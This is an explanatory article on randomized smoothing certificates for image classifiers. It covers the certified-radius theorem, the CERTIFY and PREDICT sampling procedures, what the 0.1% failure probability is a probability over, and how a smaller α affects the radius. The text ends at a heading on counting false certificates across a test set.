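# What the failure probability of a randomized smoothing certificate means

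## How does a smoothing certificate work, and where does chance enter?

Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that a classifier, typically one that labels images, will give the same answer when someone alters the input slightly. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and counts how often each label comes out. The size of the majority determines the certified radius, the distance within which no alteration can change the label that is most likely under the noise. Because the noisy copies are a random sample, the certificate has a failure probability, which researchers usually set to 0.1%. The meaning of that 0.1% depends on how the certificate is produced.

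These alterations are adversarial perturbations, which are changes that an attacker computes to make the classifier err, often so small that a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Finding them takes little computation, but random disturbances of the same size rarely produce them, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to fool. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences and shown that known attacks failed against them, but better attacks later succeeded. A certificate is a stronger kind of claim because it covers every perturbation up to a stated size, however the attacker finds it.

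### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The standard form of the technique comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), which tightened earlier guarantees by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. It starts from a base classifier f, which can be any model that takes an input x and returns a label. The technique adds Gaussian noise to x, shifting every pixel value by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The label f returns can change from one draw of noise to the next, so each label has some probability. The smoothed classifier g returns the most probable label, called A, and the probability of A is the top-class probability, p_A.

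Although its definition involves noise, g is deterministic. For a fixed model and picture, p_A is a fixed number, just as a coin's bias is fixed before anyone tosses it. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly when f is a neural network, because that would mean averaging f over all possible noise. A working system instead takes a sampled vote. It draws a finite number of noisy copies of the picture, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. This vote can vary between runs and can differ from the output of g, the classifier that the certificate describes.

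The certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

R is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is 0 at 0.5 and about 2.33 at 0.99, so the radius is zero when p_A is 0.5 and about 2.33σ when p_A is 0.99. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A exceeds one half, then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ shorter than R. The theorem holds regardless of how f works inside or how it was trained.

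The proof looks for the worst case. Fix a perturbation δ. The only known fact about f is that it returns A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, and many different functions share that property. The task is to find the one that returns A least often once the noise is centred on x + δ instead of x. Such a function should return A at the points that the shift makes rarer, and another label at the points that the shift makes more common. For Gaussian noise, how much rarer or commoner a point becomes depends only on how far it lies along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore cuts the space in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and returns A on the near side. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing, put to a new use.)

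If the boundary is linear and A has probability p_A, the boundary lies at distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. An input shifted by less than R stays on A's side, along with more than half of its noisy copies. After a shift δ of length ‖δ‖ straight toward the boundary, the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. Every other f with the same p_A gives A at least this probability after the same shift. No proof can guarantee a larger radius from p_A alone, because the linear classifier is a counterexample for any longer δ.

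The general version of the formula also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up label: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The short version replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which leaves only p_A to estimate. This can understate the radius but never overstate it. As Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, the short version gives no radius when the top label has less than half of the probability, even though the general formula can give a positive one.

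The certificate guarantees that g gives the same label throughout the neighbourhood of a picture, whether or not that label is correct.

### CERTIFY

Since p_A is unknown, Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem using a sampling procedure called CERTIFY. With their default settings, it runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the commonest label as a guess at A.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often f returns the guessed label.
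3. Turn that count into a lower limit on the label's true probability, using a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound with failure probability α = 0.001 (a confidence level of 99.9%).
4. If the lower limit is one half or less, abstain, which here means issuing no certificate. Otherwise return the label together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower limit).

The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, finds a lower bound on the probability that f returns the guessed label by ruling out values that are too low. Suppose f returned that label k times in n draws. For each candidate probability p, we calculate the chance of seeing the label k or more times, and rule p out if that chance is α or less. The lower bound is the point where the remaining values begin, which Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, writes as inf{p : P(B(n, p) ≥ k)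 > α}, where B(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p. Software usually computes the same number as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

If each vote goes to class A with probability p, all n votes do so with probability pⁿ, so the limit after a unanimous vote is the n-th root of α. Even 100,000 unanimous votes establish only that p_A is at least 0.99993. Whatever the true probability is, the limit exceeds it with probability at most α over the draw of the noise, and usually less because the bound is conservative.

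In a hypothetical example with σ = 0.5, 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the guessed label, so the observed share is 0.99. Using the formulas above, the lower limit at α = 0.001 is 0.98899 and Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is about 2.290, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. If p_A were exactly 0.99 and CERTIFY could use that value, the radius would be 1.163, so the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius by about 0.018.

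Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change 100 pixels by 25 steps each on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of about 194 for a draw with σ = 0.5 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The base classifier f has to label very grainy images correctly for p_A to get near 0.99, so developers normally train it on noisy images. Without such training the theorem still holds, but the radii shrink and certified accuracy falls sharply, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

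CERTIFY picks a label with one batch of noise and counts votes for it with another, because the Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds for a label fixed before the counting begins. If the same votes were used for both, the procedure would select a label because its count was high, and that count would tend to overstate how often the classifier returns that label under noise.

Suppose two labels are nearly tied, each with a probability of almost exactly one half. About 50,500 votes out of 100,000 are enough to raise the lower limit above one half, and for a label fixed in advance, an excess of that size has a probability of about 0.1%. With a shared batch, either label can have the excess, so the probability of overestimating the winner's share doubles to about 0.2%. The increase stops at a factor of two here because at most one label can hold over half of the votes, but the stated α would still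 be wrong. The standard-smoothing baseline in *RRISE* (2026), a paper on inferring radii with a surrogate estimator, takes this shortcut by choosing the top label from the same votes that it then counts.

The guarantee still holds if the first batch leads to a wrong guess. The guessed label then has a true probability of at most one half, so its lower limit will very probably be at most one half too, in which case CERTIFY abstains. This is one reason the first batch can be small. Another is that the top label tended to have most of the probability in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues.

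### PREDICT

A system that needs only a label, not a radius, can use PREDICT, a procedure from the same paper that takes less computation. PREDICT draws n noisy copies and finds the two most common labels, with counts n_A and n_B. It then uses a two-sided binomial test to check whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced n_A heads in n_A + n_B tosses. If the p-value is α or less, PREDICT returns the leading label, which is the sampled vote. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and only two labels in play, PREDICT returns a label if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

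The guarantee is that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. It doesn't cover whether g(x) is the right label for the picture or how often PREDICT abstains. Cohen and colleagues tested PREDICT on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds.

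Those abstention rates are for ordinary images. An attacker can cause more abstentions without leaving the certified radius by looking for a perturbation that lowers the probability of A to just over one half. The smoothed classifier g still returns A for the perturbed image, as the theorem requires, but the votes are so close that PREDICT will abstain most of the time. So a certificate for g does not quite guarantee that the deployed system will keep returning an answer.

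### Current use

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on CERTIFY, often with fewer samples. Delattre and colleagues follow it in taking the label from independent samples, and Lin and colleagues describe a small pilot batch, then 10,000 to 100,000 further samples and a Clopper–Pearson bound, as the typical implementation. The budgets in particular experiments are often at or below the bottom of that range: 100 and 10,000 samples in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), and 50 and 1,950 in the ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

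The procedure is also used outside image labelling. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints that online platforms use to recognise near-copies of known pictures. The two labels are "match" and "no match", and the paper uses 100 samples for the guess, 5,000 for the count, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.001. With the full defence, seven of the eight hashes have the same average certified radius, 0.2993. The formulas give the same value for 5,000 unanimous votes, since the 5,000th root of 0.001 is 0.99862 and 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99862) is 0.2993. The sample size therefore limited the certified radius for those seven hashes, and the true radius may be larger.

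### The step that depends on chance

Given p_A, the theorem about g holds with certainty for every perturbation shorter than R. In practice p_A is unknown, so CERTIFY uses a lower limit in its place. If the limit is at or below the true p_A, the certificate is true, though its radius may be smaller than R. A certificate can be false, meaning that some perturbation within its stated radius changes g's answer, only if the limit is too high. Voráček accordingly describes the failure probability as the probability of overestimating p_A. In the worked example, the certified radius of 1.145 is safe if the true p_A is at least 0.98899, and the 100,000 draws of noise are the only evidence that it is.

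Comparisons of defences tend to overlook this division. Brau and colleagues list randomized smoothing as a method that certifies "only in probabilistic terms", in contrast to networks whose architecture limits how fast their output can change. The description is fair for the procedure as a whole, but the probability comes entirely from estimating p_A. Some variants of smoothing avoid the estimate by using noise that can take only a small number of distinct values. A computer can then run f on all of them and obtain p_A exactly, which makes the certificate deterministic. Gaussian noise on an image has too many possible values for this, so the standard method still needs the estimate, and with it α.

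## What is the failure probability a probability over?

The failure probability α is a probability over the random noise that CERTIFY draws. The classifier and the picture stay the same while the noise varies, and a run counts as a failure if it produces a certificate that at least one perturbation can break. Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee as Proposition 2 of their paper. In terms of failures, it is:

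For every base classifier f and every input x,

With probability at most α, CERTIFY returns a label ĉ and a radius R such that g(x + δ) ≠ ĉ for some δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

P is a probability over the noise in both batches, the 100 copies for the guess and the 100,000 for the count. The user fixes the noise level σ and the two sample sizes beforehand.

α limits how often a run of CERTIFY ends in a false certificate. A run that abstains never counts as a failure, however fragile g is around x, so the share of false certificates among those issued can exceed α.

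### The proof

Let ĉ be the label chosen from the first batch, and let p be the true probability that f returns ĉ on a noisy copy of x. The second batch is independent of the first, so p is a constant by the time the counting begins. Let L be the lower limit that CERTIFY computes from the count.

1. The probability that L exceeds p is at most α. The Clopper–Pearson method puts L above p only if the count lands in the upper tail of the distribution that it really follows, and the whole of that tail has probability at most α.
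2. CERTIFY returns a certificate only if L is above one half. If L is also no greater than p, then the theorem from the previous section applies with L in place of p_A. It gives g(x + δ) = ĉ for every δ shorter than σΦ⁻¹(L), which is exactly the radius on the certificate.
3. A false certificate therefore requires L > p, which has probability at most α. This is true for every guess the first batch could produce, so it is also true when we average over the guesses.

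### What the guarantee covers

In the formula, "for some δ" is inside the probability, which makes the guarantee much stronger than a separate guarantee for each perturbation. Suppose we knew only that any given perturbation breaks the certificate with probability at most 0.1%. There could then be 1,000 perturbations that break the certificate on non-overlapping sets of noise draws, each with probability 0.1%. Every certificate would have a perturbation that breaks it, and an attacker who searched for long enough would always find it.

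Proposition 2 excludes this case because all the perturbations depend on the same random error. They can break the certificate only if L is too high. CERTIFY estimates one number at x without testing any perturbations, and the theorem extends the result to the whole ball around x.

An attacker can therefore choose the perturbation last, after studying f, the certificate and even the noise that CERTIFY used. If the certificate is true, this doesn't help, because no perturbation within the certified radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. The input x, however, must be chosen before CERTIFY draws the noise. If an attacker saw the noise first and picked x to suit it, the count would no longer follow the binomial distribution and step 1 would fail.

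"For every x" comes outside the probability, so the guarantee doesn't involve a data distribution. It holds equally for an ordinary photograph, an image of static, and the hardest image in a dataset. Zargarbashi and colleagues call classical certification pointwise for this reason, whereas their own guarantee is an average over future data.

The true label of the picture doesn't appear in the formula either. PREDICT's guarantee also leaves it out, and Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet by scoring each prediction twice. They called a prediction "correct" if it matched the true label and "accurate" if it matched g, using the vote of 100,000 noisy copies as their best estimate of g. With 10,000 copies per prediction, 69% of the predictions were both correct and accurate, and 30% were accurate but incorrect. PREDICT abstained on the remaining 1%, and the share of inaccurate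 predictions rounded to zero. So g misclassified about 30% of the pictures, and a true certificate for one of those guarantees that g will make the same mistake throughout the radius.

The formula relies on the noise being Gaussian. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the random number generator that supplies the noise. One version of their attack changed at most one bit in every 64 and, in a test on 500 small colour images, inflated the certified radius by a factor of up to 81. The standard American test suite for random number generators failed to detect their attacks. A user who ran CERTIFY with the altered generator would still see α = 0.001 on the certificate, but α would no longer bound the failure probability. α also doesn't account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, because the proof assumes all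 numbers are exact.

### Attacks, volumes, images and certainty

Because g is deterministic, a perturbation that changes its answer does so every time. If the certificate is true, no such perturbation exists within the radius, so no number of attempts will succeed. If it is false, at least one exists, and how long an attacker needs to find it depends on the method of attack and on f, not on α. An α of 0.001 therefore does not mean that one attempt in a thousand will succeed.

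Dahiya and colleagues come close to this misreading when they write that the probability that an adversarial example "can be found" within the certified radius is less than 0.1%. This is loose but defensible if "can be found" means "exists" and the probability is over runs of CERTIFY, but it is wrong if it describes an attacker's chances against a particular certificate.

The same passage makes the wrong reading more likely because it also gives a 17% probability of finding an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius and a 53% probability within twice the radius. Cohen and colleagues obtained these two figures by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier. The figures are the shares of certified images on which one particular attack succeeded, so a better attack could raise them. The 0.1% is a share of noise draws and does not depend on the attack.

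A wrong vote inside the certified radius doesn't prove that the certificate is false, because a deployed system returns only a sampled vote. The perturbation may only have brought g close to a tie, with the noise tipping the vote. An appendix to *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this objection to a reported attack on smoothing certificates. The attackers appeared to have counted a bare majority as success, and they refined their perturbations over many rounds, which made a chance success more likely. Showing that a certificate is false requires a confidence bound at the perturbed input as well, with a clear gap between the two labels.

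A failure probability of 0.1% also does not mean that 0.1% of the ball around x is unsafe. None of the ball is unsafe if the certificate is true, and the unsafe part can be extremely small if it is false. For example, suppose that x is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 pixel values, and that f is linear with its boundary at a distance of 1.140 from x, while the certificate gives a radius of 1.145. The unsafe part is the thin cap of the ball that lies beyond the boundary. It takes up less than one part in 10 to the power of 155,000 of the ball's volume, because in so many dimensions almost none of a ball's volume lies far out in any one direction. Random sampling would never hit the cap, but an attacker who works out the right direction could move straight into it.

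α also doesn't mean that 0.1% of images are unprotected. It can't be a probability over images, because Proposition 2 includes no rule for drawing them. The share of images without a useful certificate is usually far above 0.1%, for reasons that have little to do with α. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25, CERTIFY returned the correct label with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the images. For the other 51%, it abstained, returned the wrong label, or returned a smaller radius.

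The user chooses the 99.9% confidence level, so it doesn't measure the model's confidence in its label. Raising α from 0.1% to 1% lowers the confidence level to 99% without changing the model or the picture. The top-class probability p_A is closer to what people usually mean by a model's certainty. In the previous section's example, where 99,000 of 100,000 votes agreed, p_A was probably about 0.99. But p_A only measures how consistently f gives the label under noise, so it can be high even when the label is wrong.

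*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that a standard certificate contains little information about how confident a user should be in the label. The paper instead develops certificates for the classifier's confidence score, but cautions that this score may not match the probability that the prediction is correct.

### A certificate already issued

A certificate that has already been issued is easy to misread. If CERTIFY has returned a radius of 1.145 at α = 0.001, it is a mistake to conclude that g keeps its label within 1.145 of this picture with a probability of 99.9%.

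Before the run, the probability that it would not end in a false certificate was at least 99.9%. After the run, the label and the radius are fixed. Since g is deterministic, it either returns that label throughout the ball of that radius or it doesn't, and there is no noise left for the probability to be over.

Voráček briefly remarks that confidence intervals provide no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate. The same paper uses the common shorthand "with probability at least 1 − α, robust radius is at least r". This is correct as long as r stands for whatever radius the procedure will return, but not when a reader replaces r with a specific computed radius such as 1.145.

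Much of the literature uses wording that makes this substitution easy. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes certificates as holding with a confidence level of 1 − α. This is accepted statistical shorthand, but readers have to know what statisticians mean by confidence. Cohen and colleagues are precise in their main text, where the 0.1% is an upper limit on the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius too large for g. An appendix refers more loosely to a probability of at most α that "any example's certification is inaccurate", which could just as well describe a certification already made.

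*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a 0.1% chance of returning a falsely certified data point. It correctly applies the chance to returning a certificate, but the chance should be "at most 0.1%". For example, if f returns the guessed label with a probability above 0.99993, no outcome of 100,000 votes can push the lower limit above that probability, so the chance is zero.

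Dahiya et al. and *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, make a smaller mistake by calling α itself the confidence level. Taken literally, this would mean a confidence of 0.1%, but it doesn't affect the calculations.

The safest wordings mention the noise. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) keeps the phrase "over the randomness in CERTIFY" when restating Proposition 2, and Sun and colleagues write "over the certification samples".

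The problem is much older than randomized smoothing. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, define the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy as taking the success rate of a procedure as the probability that one particular result is right. They illustrate it with a silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure returns an interval containing all numbers, and otherwise it returns an empty interval. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure because it captures the true value half of the time. But anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it contains the true value, so the 50% no longer applies to that interval.

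A similar procedure for certificates would ignore the picture. It abstains in 99.9% of runs and certifies the label "dog" with a radius of 1,000 in the rest. This satisfies the inequality in Proposition 2 with α = 0.001 for every f and x, yet for any ordinary classifier practically all of its certificates are false.

CERTIFY is far better than this because it uses the votes, but it can do the same thing on a particular picture. Suppose f returns "wolf" with a probability just above one half and "dog" with a probability just below, and the first batch suggests "dog". CERTIFY will then abstain in about 999 runs out of 1,000. In the remaining run it certifies "dog", and that certificate is false because g returns "wolf" for the unperturbed picture. The procedure's guarantee still holds, even though every certificate it issues for "dog" on this picture is false.

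Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, held that the stated probability does not apply to an interval already computed. Morey and colleagues quote his answer to whether it does: "obviously in the negative". For Neyman, a confidence interval was a rule for action, in which the user behaves as if the true value were in the interval, knowing that this will rarely lead to error in the long run. Similarly, a user can treat every certificate as true, and in repeated runs on any given picture the user will be wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

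Few people seem to keep the distinction in mind. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, finds misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience.

### What a Bayesian statement would need

Bayesian statistics can give a probability for a single certificate, but it needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the unknown p_A was before the votes came in. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that an interval with a 95% probability of containing the true value requires such a prior in addition to the assumptions behind an ordinary confidence interval. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised the same issue when Neyman first presented the theory of confidence intervals. Bowley argued that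 after seeing the data, we know that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened, and we can't weigh these two possibilities without a prior judgement.

For a certificate, let π(p) be the prior density and suppose k of the n votes went to the guessed label. Bayes' rule multiplies π(p) by the likelihood of the votes, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and rescales the product so that its total is 1. The probability that the lower limit L is too high is the part of this distribution below L.

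The probability that L is too high, given the observed votes, can be close to α. In the worked example, k is 99,000, n is 100,000 and L is 0.98899. With a uniform prior, under which all values of p_A from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, this probability is 0.0999%. It is close to α because L is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the uniform prior leads to a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, which is almost identical for so many votes. Someone who really holds that prior can say that L is right with a probability of about 99.9%.

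Other priors give different answers, even with the same votes, radius and α. Suppose earlier evidence had narrowed p_A to two values, 0.99 and 0.98895, which is just below L. The 100,000 votes are about 183 times as likely under 0.99 as under 0.98895. If the two values were equally plausible before the votes, the probability that L is too high is about 0.5%, or five times α. If the lower value had a prior probability of 99%, that probability is about 35%.

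These are probabilities that CERTIFY has overestimated p_A. An overestimate makes the certificate false only if f also behaves badly enough near x, so they are upper limits on the probability that the certificate is false. Calculating the exact probability would require a prior on how f behaves throughout the neighbourhood, and there is no obvious way to write one down for a large neural network.

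The most natural source for a prior on p_A is the spread of p_A across other pictures, but this spread depends on which pictures one considers relevant. A Bayesian statement based on this prior would therefore depend on a data distribution, which Proposition 2 does not need.

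## How often are certificates false, and what does a smaller failure probability cost?

The actual rate of false certificates is usually below α because CERTIFY can overestimate p_A less often than α allows, and because an overestimate makes a certificate false only if g changes its label within the resulting radius. Lowering α shrinks the certified radius only slightly when the number of samples is large.

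### How often the lower limit is too high

The guessed label can get from 0 to n votes, so Clopper–Pearson can return only n + 1 different lower limits. Its error rate gets close to α only when p_A is just below one of them. Voráček illustrates this with two votes and α = 0.05. The lower limit is 0 if neither vote goes to the guessed label, 0.025 if one does, and 0.224 if both do. If p_A is just below 0.224, the limit is too high whenever both votes go to the label, which happens 5% of the time. If p_A is 0.1, this happens 1% of the time. If p_A is above 0.224, the limit is never too high.

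The same pattern appears with 100 votes and α = 0.001. A unanimous vote gives a limit of 0.933, so for any p_A above 0.933 the coverage (the probability that the limit is at or below p_A) is 100% instead of the nominal 99.9%. For smaller values of p_A, the error rate rises and falls in a saw-tooth pattern. A binomial calculation gives an error rate of about 0.009% when p_A is just above 0.911. The rate climbs to 0.1% as p_A approaches 0.933, then drops to zero above it.

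With 100,000 votes, the standard sample size, the sawtooth pattern in the error rate is much finer. When p_A is exactly 0.99, the Clopper–Pearson limit is too high in about 0.093% of runs. The error rate falls to zero only when p_A is above 0.99993. The error rate is therefore close to the allowed 0.1%, except on pictures that f labels almost perfectly under noise.

Voráček removes this slack by adding a random number to the calculation. The randomized version draws w uniformly between 0 and 1, and after k votes for the guessed label it returns the limit

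inf{p : P(B(n, p) > k) + w · P(B(n, p) = k) > α}.

Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary limit. A smaller w gives a higher limit, between the ordinary limits for k and k + 1 votes. In the two-vote example, suppose p_A is 0.5. Both votes go to the label 25% of the time, and the limit then exceeds 0.5 if w is below 0.2, so the error rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. The coverage is likewise exactly 1 − α for other values of p_A. Voráček also proves that the method is optimal, in the sense that no other valid interval rules out values below the true p_A more often.

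The effect on radii is largest where p_A is high. Voráček found this on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with σ = 0.12 and α = 0.001. When all n votes agree, the randomized limit is the n-th root of α/w. With w = 0.5, this raises the radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ for 100 votes and from 3.81σ to 3.84σ for 100,000.

The radii are larger because the method uses the whole error allowance, so overestimates occur at the full rate α even on pictures where the ordinary method never makes one. Two people with identical votes can also get different radii. After a unanimous vote, about one draw of w in 1,000 falls below α. The formula then rules out every value of p_A, and an implementation needs another rule, such as abstaining. Lin and colleagues still described the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit as the common choice in 2026.

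### When an overestimate does no harm

If f is linear, every overestimate of p_A produces a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, so the nearest point where g changes its label lies exactly at the radius given by the true p_A. For a linear f with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, that radius is 1.163, and CERTIFY with 100,000 votes issues a false certificate in about 0.093% of runs.

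Even when these certificates are false, they overstate the radius by only about 0.0017 on average, according to the same binomial calculation. The overestimate reaches 0.01 in about one run in a million. So nearly all overestimates are harmless if a classifier's margin is even slightly larger than the linear classifier's.

One source of margin is the short radius formula, which assumes that a single rival label has all the probability that A doesn't. If p_A is 0.6 and the runner-up has only 0.1, the short formula gives a radius of 0.25σ, while the general formula guarantees 0.77σ, so a small error in p_A can't make the stated radius unsafe. In an experiment by Voráček on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the average certified radius was 0.50 with the short formula and 0.61 with the general one.

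The certified radius may also be smaller than the true robust radius because the network's decision boundary is less vulnerable than the worst case the certificate allows for. The ImageNet attack by Cohen and colleagues succeeded on only 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius. If the network had been linear, a perfect attack would have succeeded on practically every image at either distance.

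Suppose that on some picture g keeps its label out to 1.5 times the radius that p_A implies. A certificate for that picture is false only if it overstates this radius by more than half. With p_A = 0.99 and 100,000 votes, the probability of such an error is less than 10^-400, so the 0.1% failure probability far overstates the risk for that picture.

But the attack can't show how many images are like this. It took 20 steps per image, using 1,000 noisy copies to choose the direction of each step, and it maximised the network's average loss under noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker really wants to make another label more probable than the correct one, so the 17% may be too low. The attack also doesn't show how many labels change just outside the certified radius, where a typical overestimate would matter. CERTIFY's rate of false certificates on real networks is probably well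 below 0.1%, but these results aren't enough to estimate it.

### The price of a smaller α

A user who finds 0.1% too high can choose a smaller α, which changes the lower limit but not the votes. If all n votes agree, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this radius for three sample sizes, and also the radius for the running example, in which 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the guessed label.

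| Votes for the guessed label | α = 10⁻³ | α = 10⁻⁶ | α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 1.50σ | 1.13σ | 0.89σ |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.99σ | 2.87σ |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.64σ | 3.53σ |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 2.29σ | 2.27σ | 2.26σ |

In the running example σ is 0.5, so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.135, a loss of 0.8%. Lowering α to one in a billion reduces the radius to 1.128, a total loss of about 1.5%. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the corresponding losses are 4.6% and 7.4%.

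These losses are small because α enters the calculation through its logarithm. After a unanimous vote, the lower limit is about ln(1/α)/n below 1. Reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles ln(1/α), from 6.9 to 13.8. When the votes are divided, the gap between the observed share and the lower limit grows even more slowly, roughly with the square root of ln(1/α), as Voráček notes.

Using more copies can make up the loss. For a unanimous vote, 200,000 copies at α = 10⁻⁶ give exactly the same radius as 100,000 copies at α = 10⁻³. In the running example, keeping the original allowance for sampling error would take about 2.4 times as many copies. Extending the radius requires a far larger increase. At α = 10⁻³, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies even when the vote is unanimous, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

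Cohen and colleagues plotted certified accuracy on ImageNet for several values of α, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, and concluded that it "is not very sensitive to α". Certified accuracy is the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly with at least a given radius. By the formula, the curves should differ most at the largest radii, because the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at this noise level falls from 0.95 at α = 10⁻³ to 0.91 at 10⁻⁶. Voráček also calls the role of α "rather minor" for Euclidean distance, and describes it as even smaller for perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

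Lowering α often doesn't change the result. Voráček observes that in most work on robustness, the only question is whether a picture is safe at a radius chosen beforehand. If that radius is 1.0, the running example passes at all three values of α. Its 99,000 votes would still certify a radius of 1.0 with α set to 10 to the power of −200. Long before α gets that small, failures it doesn't cover, such as those caused by rounding errors, become the larger risk. Because of the same logarithm, dividing α among many tests also has little effect.

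Lowering the failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ does affect two kinds of certificate. With only 100 samples, it reduces the best possible radius by a quarter, as the first row of the table shows. Pictures on which the vote is nearly tied can also lose their certificates. With 100,000 samples, the share of votes needed to avoid abstaining rises from 50.49% to 50.75%, so a picture with a share between the two goes from a very small radius to none.

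### Recognising a false certificate

CERTIFY's output looks the same whether or not the certificate is true. To prove a certificate false, someone has to show with confidence that g returns a different label at some perturbation within the stated radius.

A bare majority for another label among noisy copies is very weak evidence that a certificate is false. If CERTIFY returns a radius of 1.145 for the earlier linear classifier with p_A = 0.99, the certificate is true, because the boundary is at 1.163. But at the edge of the certified ball, in the direction of the boundary, f returns the certified label on only 51.5% of noisy copies. In a vote of 100 copies, the other label wins about 35% of the time. An attacker who tried ten perturbations near that point, with new noise for each, would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one apparent success.

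Because of this problem, Voráček and Hein (2022, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*) questioned the attack described in the previous section, which comes from Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022, *Getting a-Round Guarantees*). Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce the attack but don't rule out that it worked. Their objection doesn't affect the attacks listed in Jin and colleagues' abstract, which target linear classifiers and networks with conservative certificates, because the output of those classifiers doesn't depend on a random vote.

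In a sound test, the attacker can search for a perturbation in any way, but must then choose one and test it with fresh noise. PREDICT is suitable for this step. If it returns a label other than the certified one, either the certificate is false or PREDICT has made an error, which has a probability of at most its own α. If it abstains, the attacker has shown nothing. An attacker who wants to test several perturbations has to divide α among them.

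Voráček and Hein's main counterexample easily meets this standard. They built a classifier for single numbers that exploits rounding errors. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around the input 210/255. The input 0 is only 0.82 away, but just 46% of its 100,000 noisy copies received the certified label. That is about 25 standard deviations below one half, too far to be due to chance.

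False certificates caused by sampling error are much harder to expose. In the linear example, they overstate the radius by about 0.0017 on average, and at the edge of such a ball in the worst direction, f still returns the certified label on about 49.86% of noisy copies. Even if an attacker already knew that direction, PREDICT would need roughly 1.5 million copies to have an even chance of returning the other label at α = 0.001. Estimating p_A again at the original picture doesn't require knowing the direction, but it takes more than 10 million copies. For a nonlinear network, it would show only that CERTIFY had overestimated p_A.

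## What does a per-input failure probability imply for a whole test set?

Researchers usually run CERTIFY on hundreds or thousands of test images and report the share that receive the correct label and a large enough radius. Each run has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so the results for a large test set may well include some. These usually change the reported percentage very little.

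### Counting false certificates

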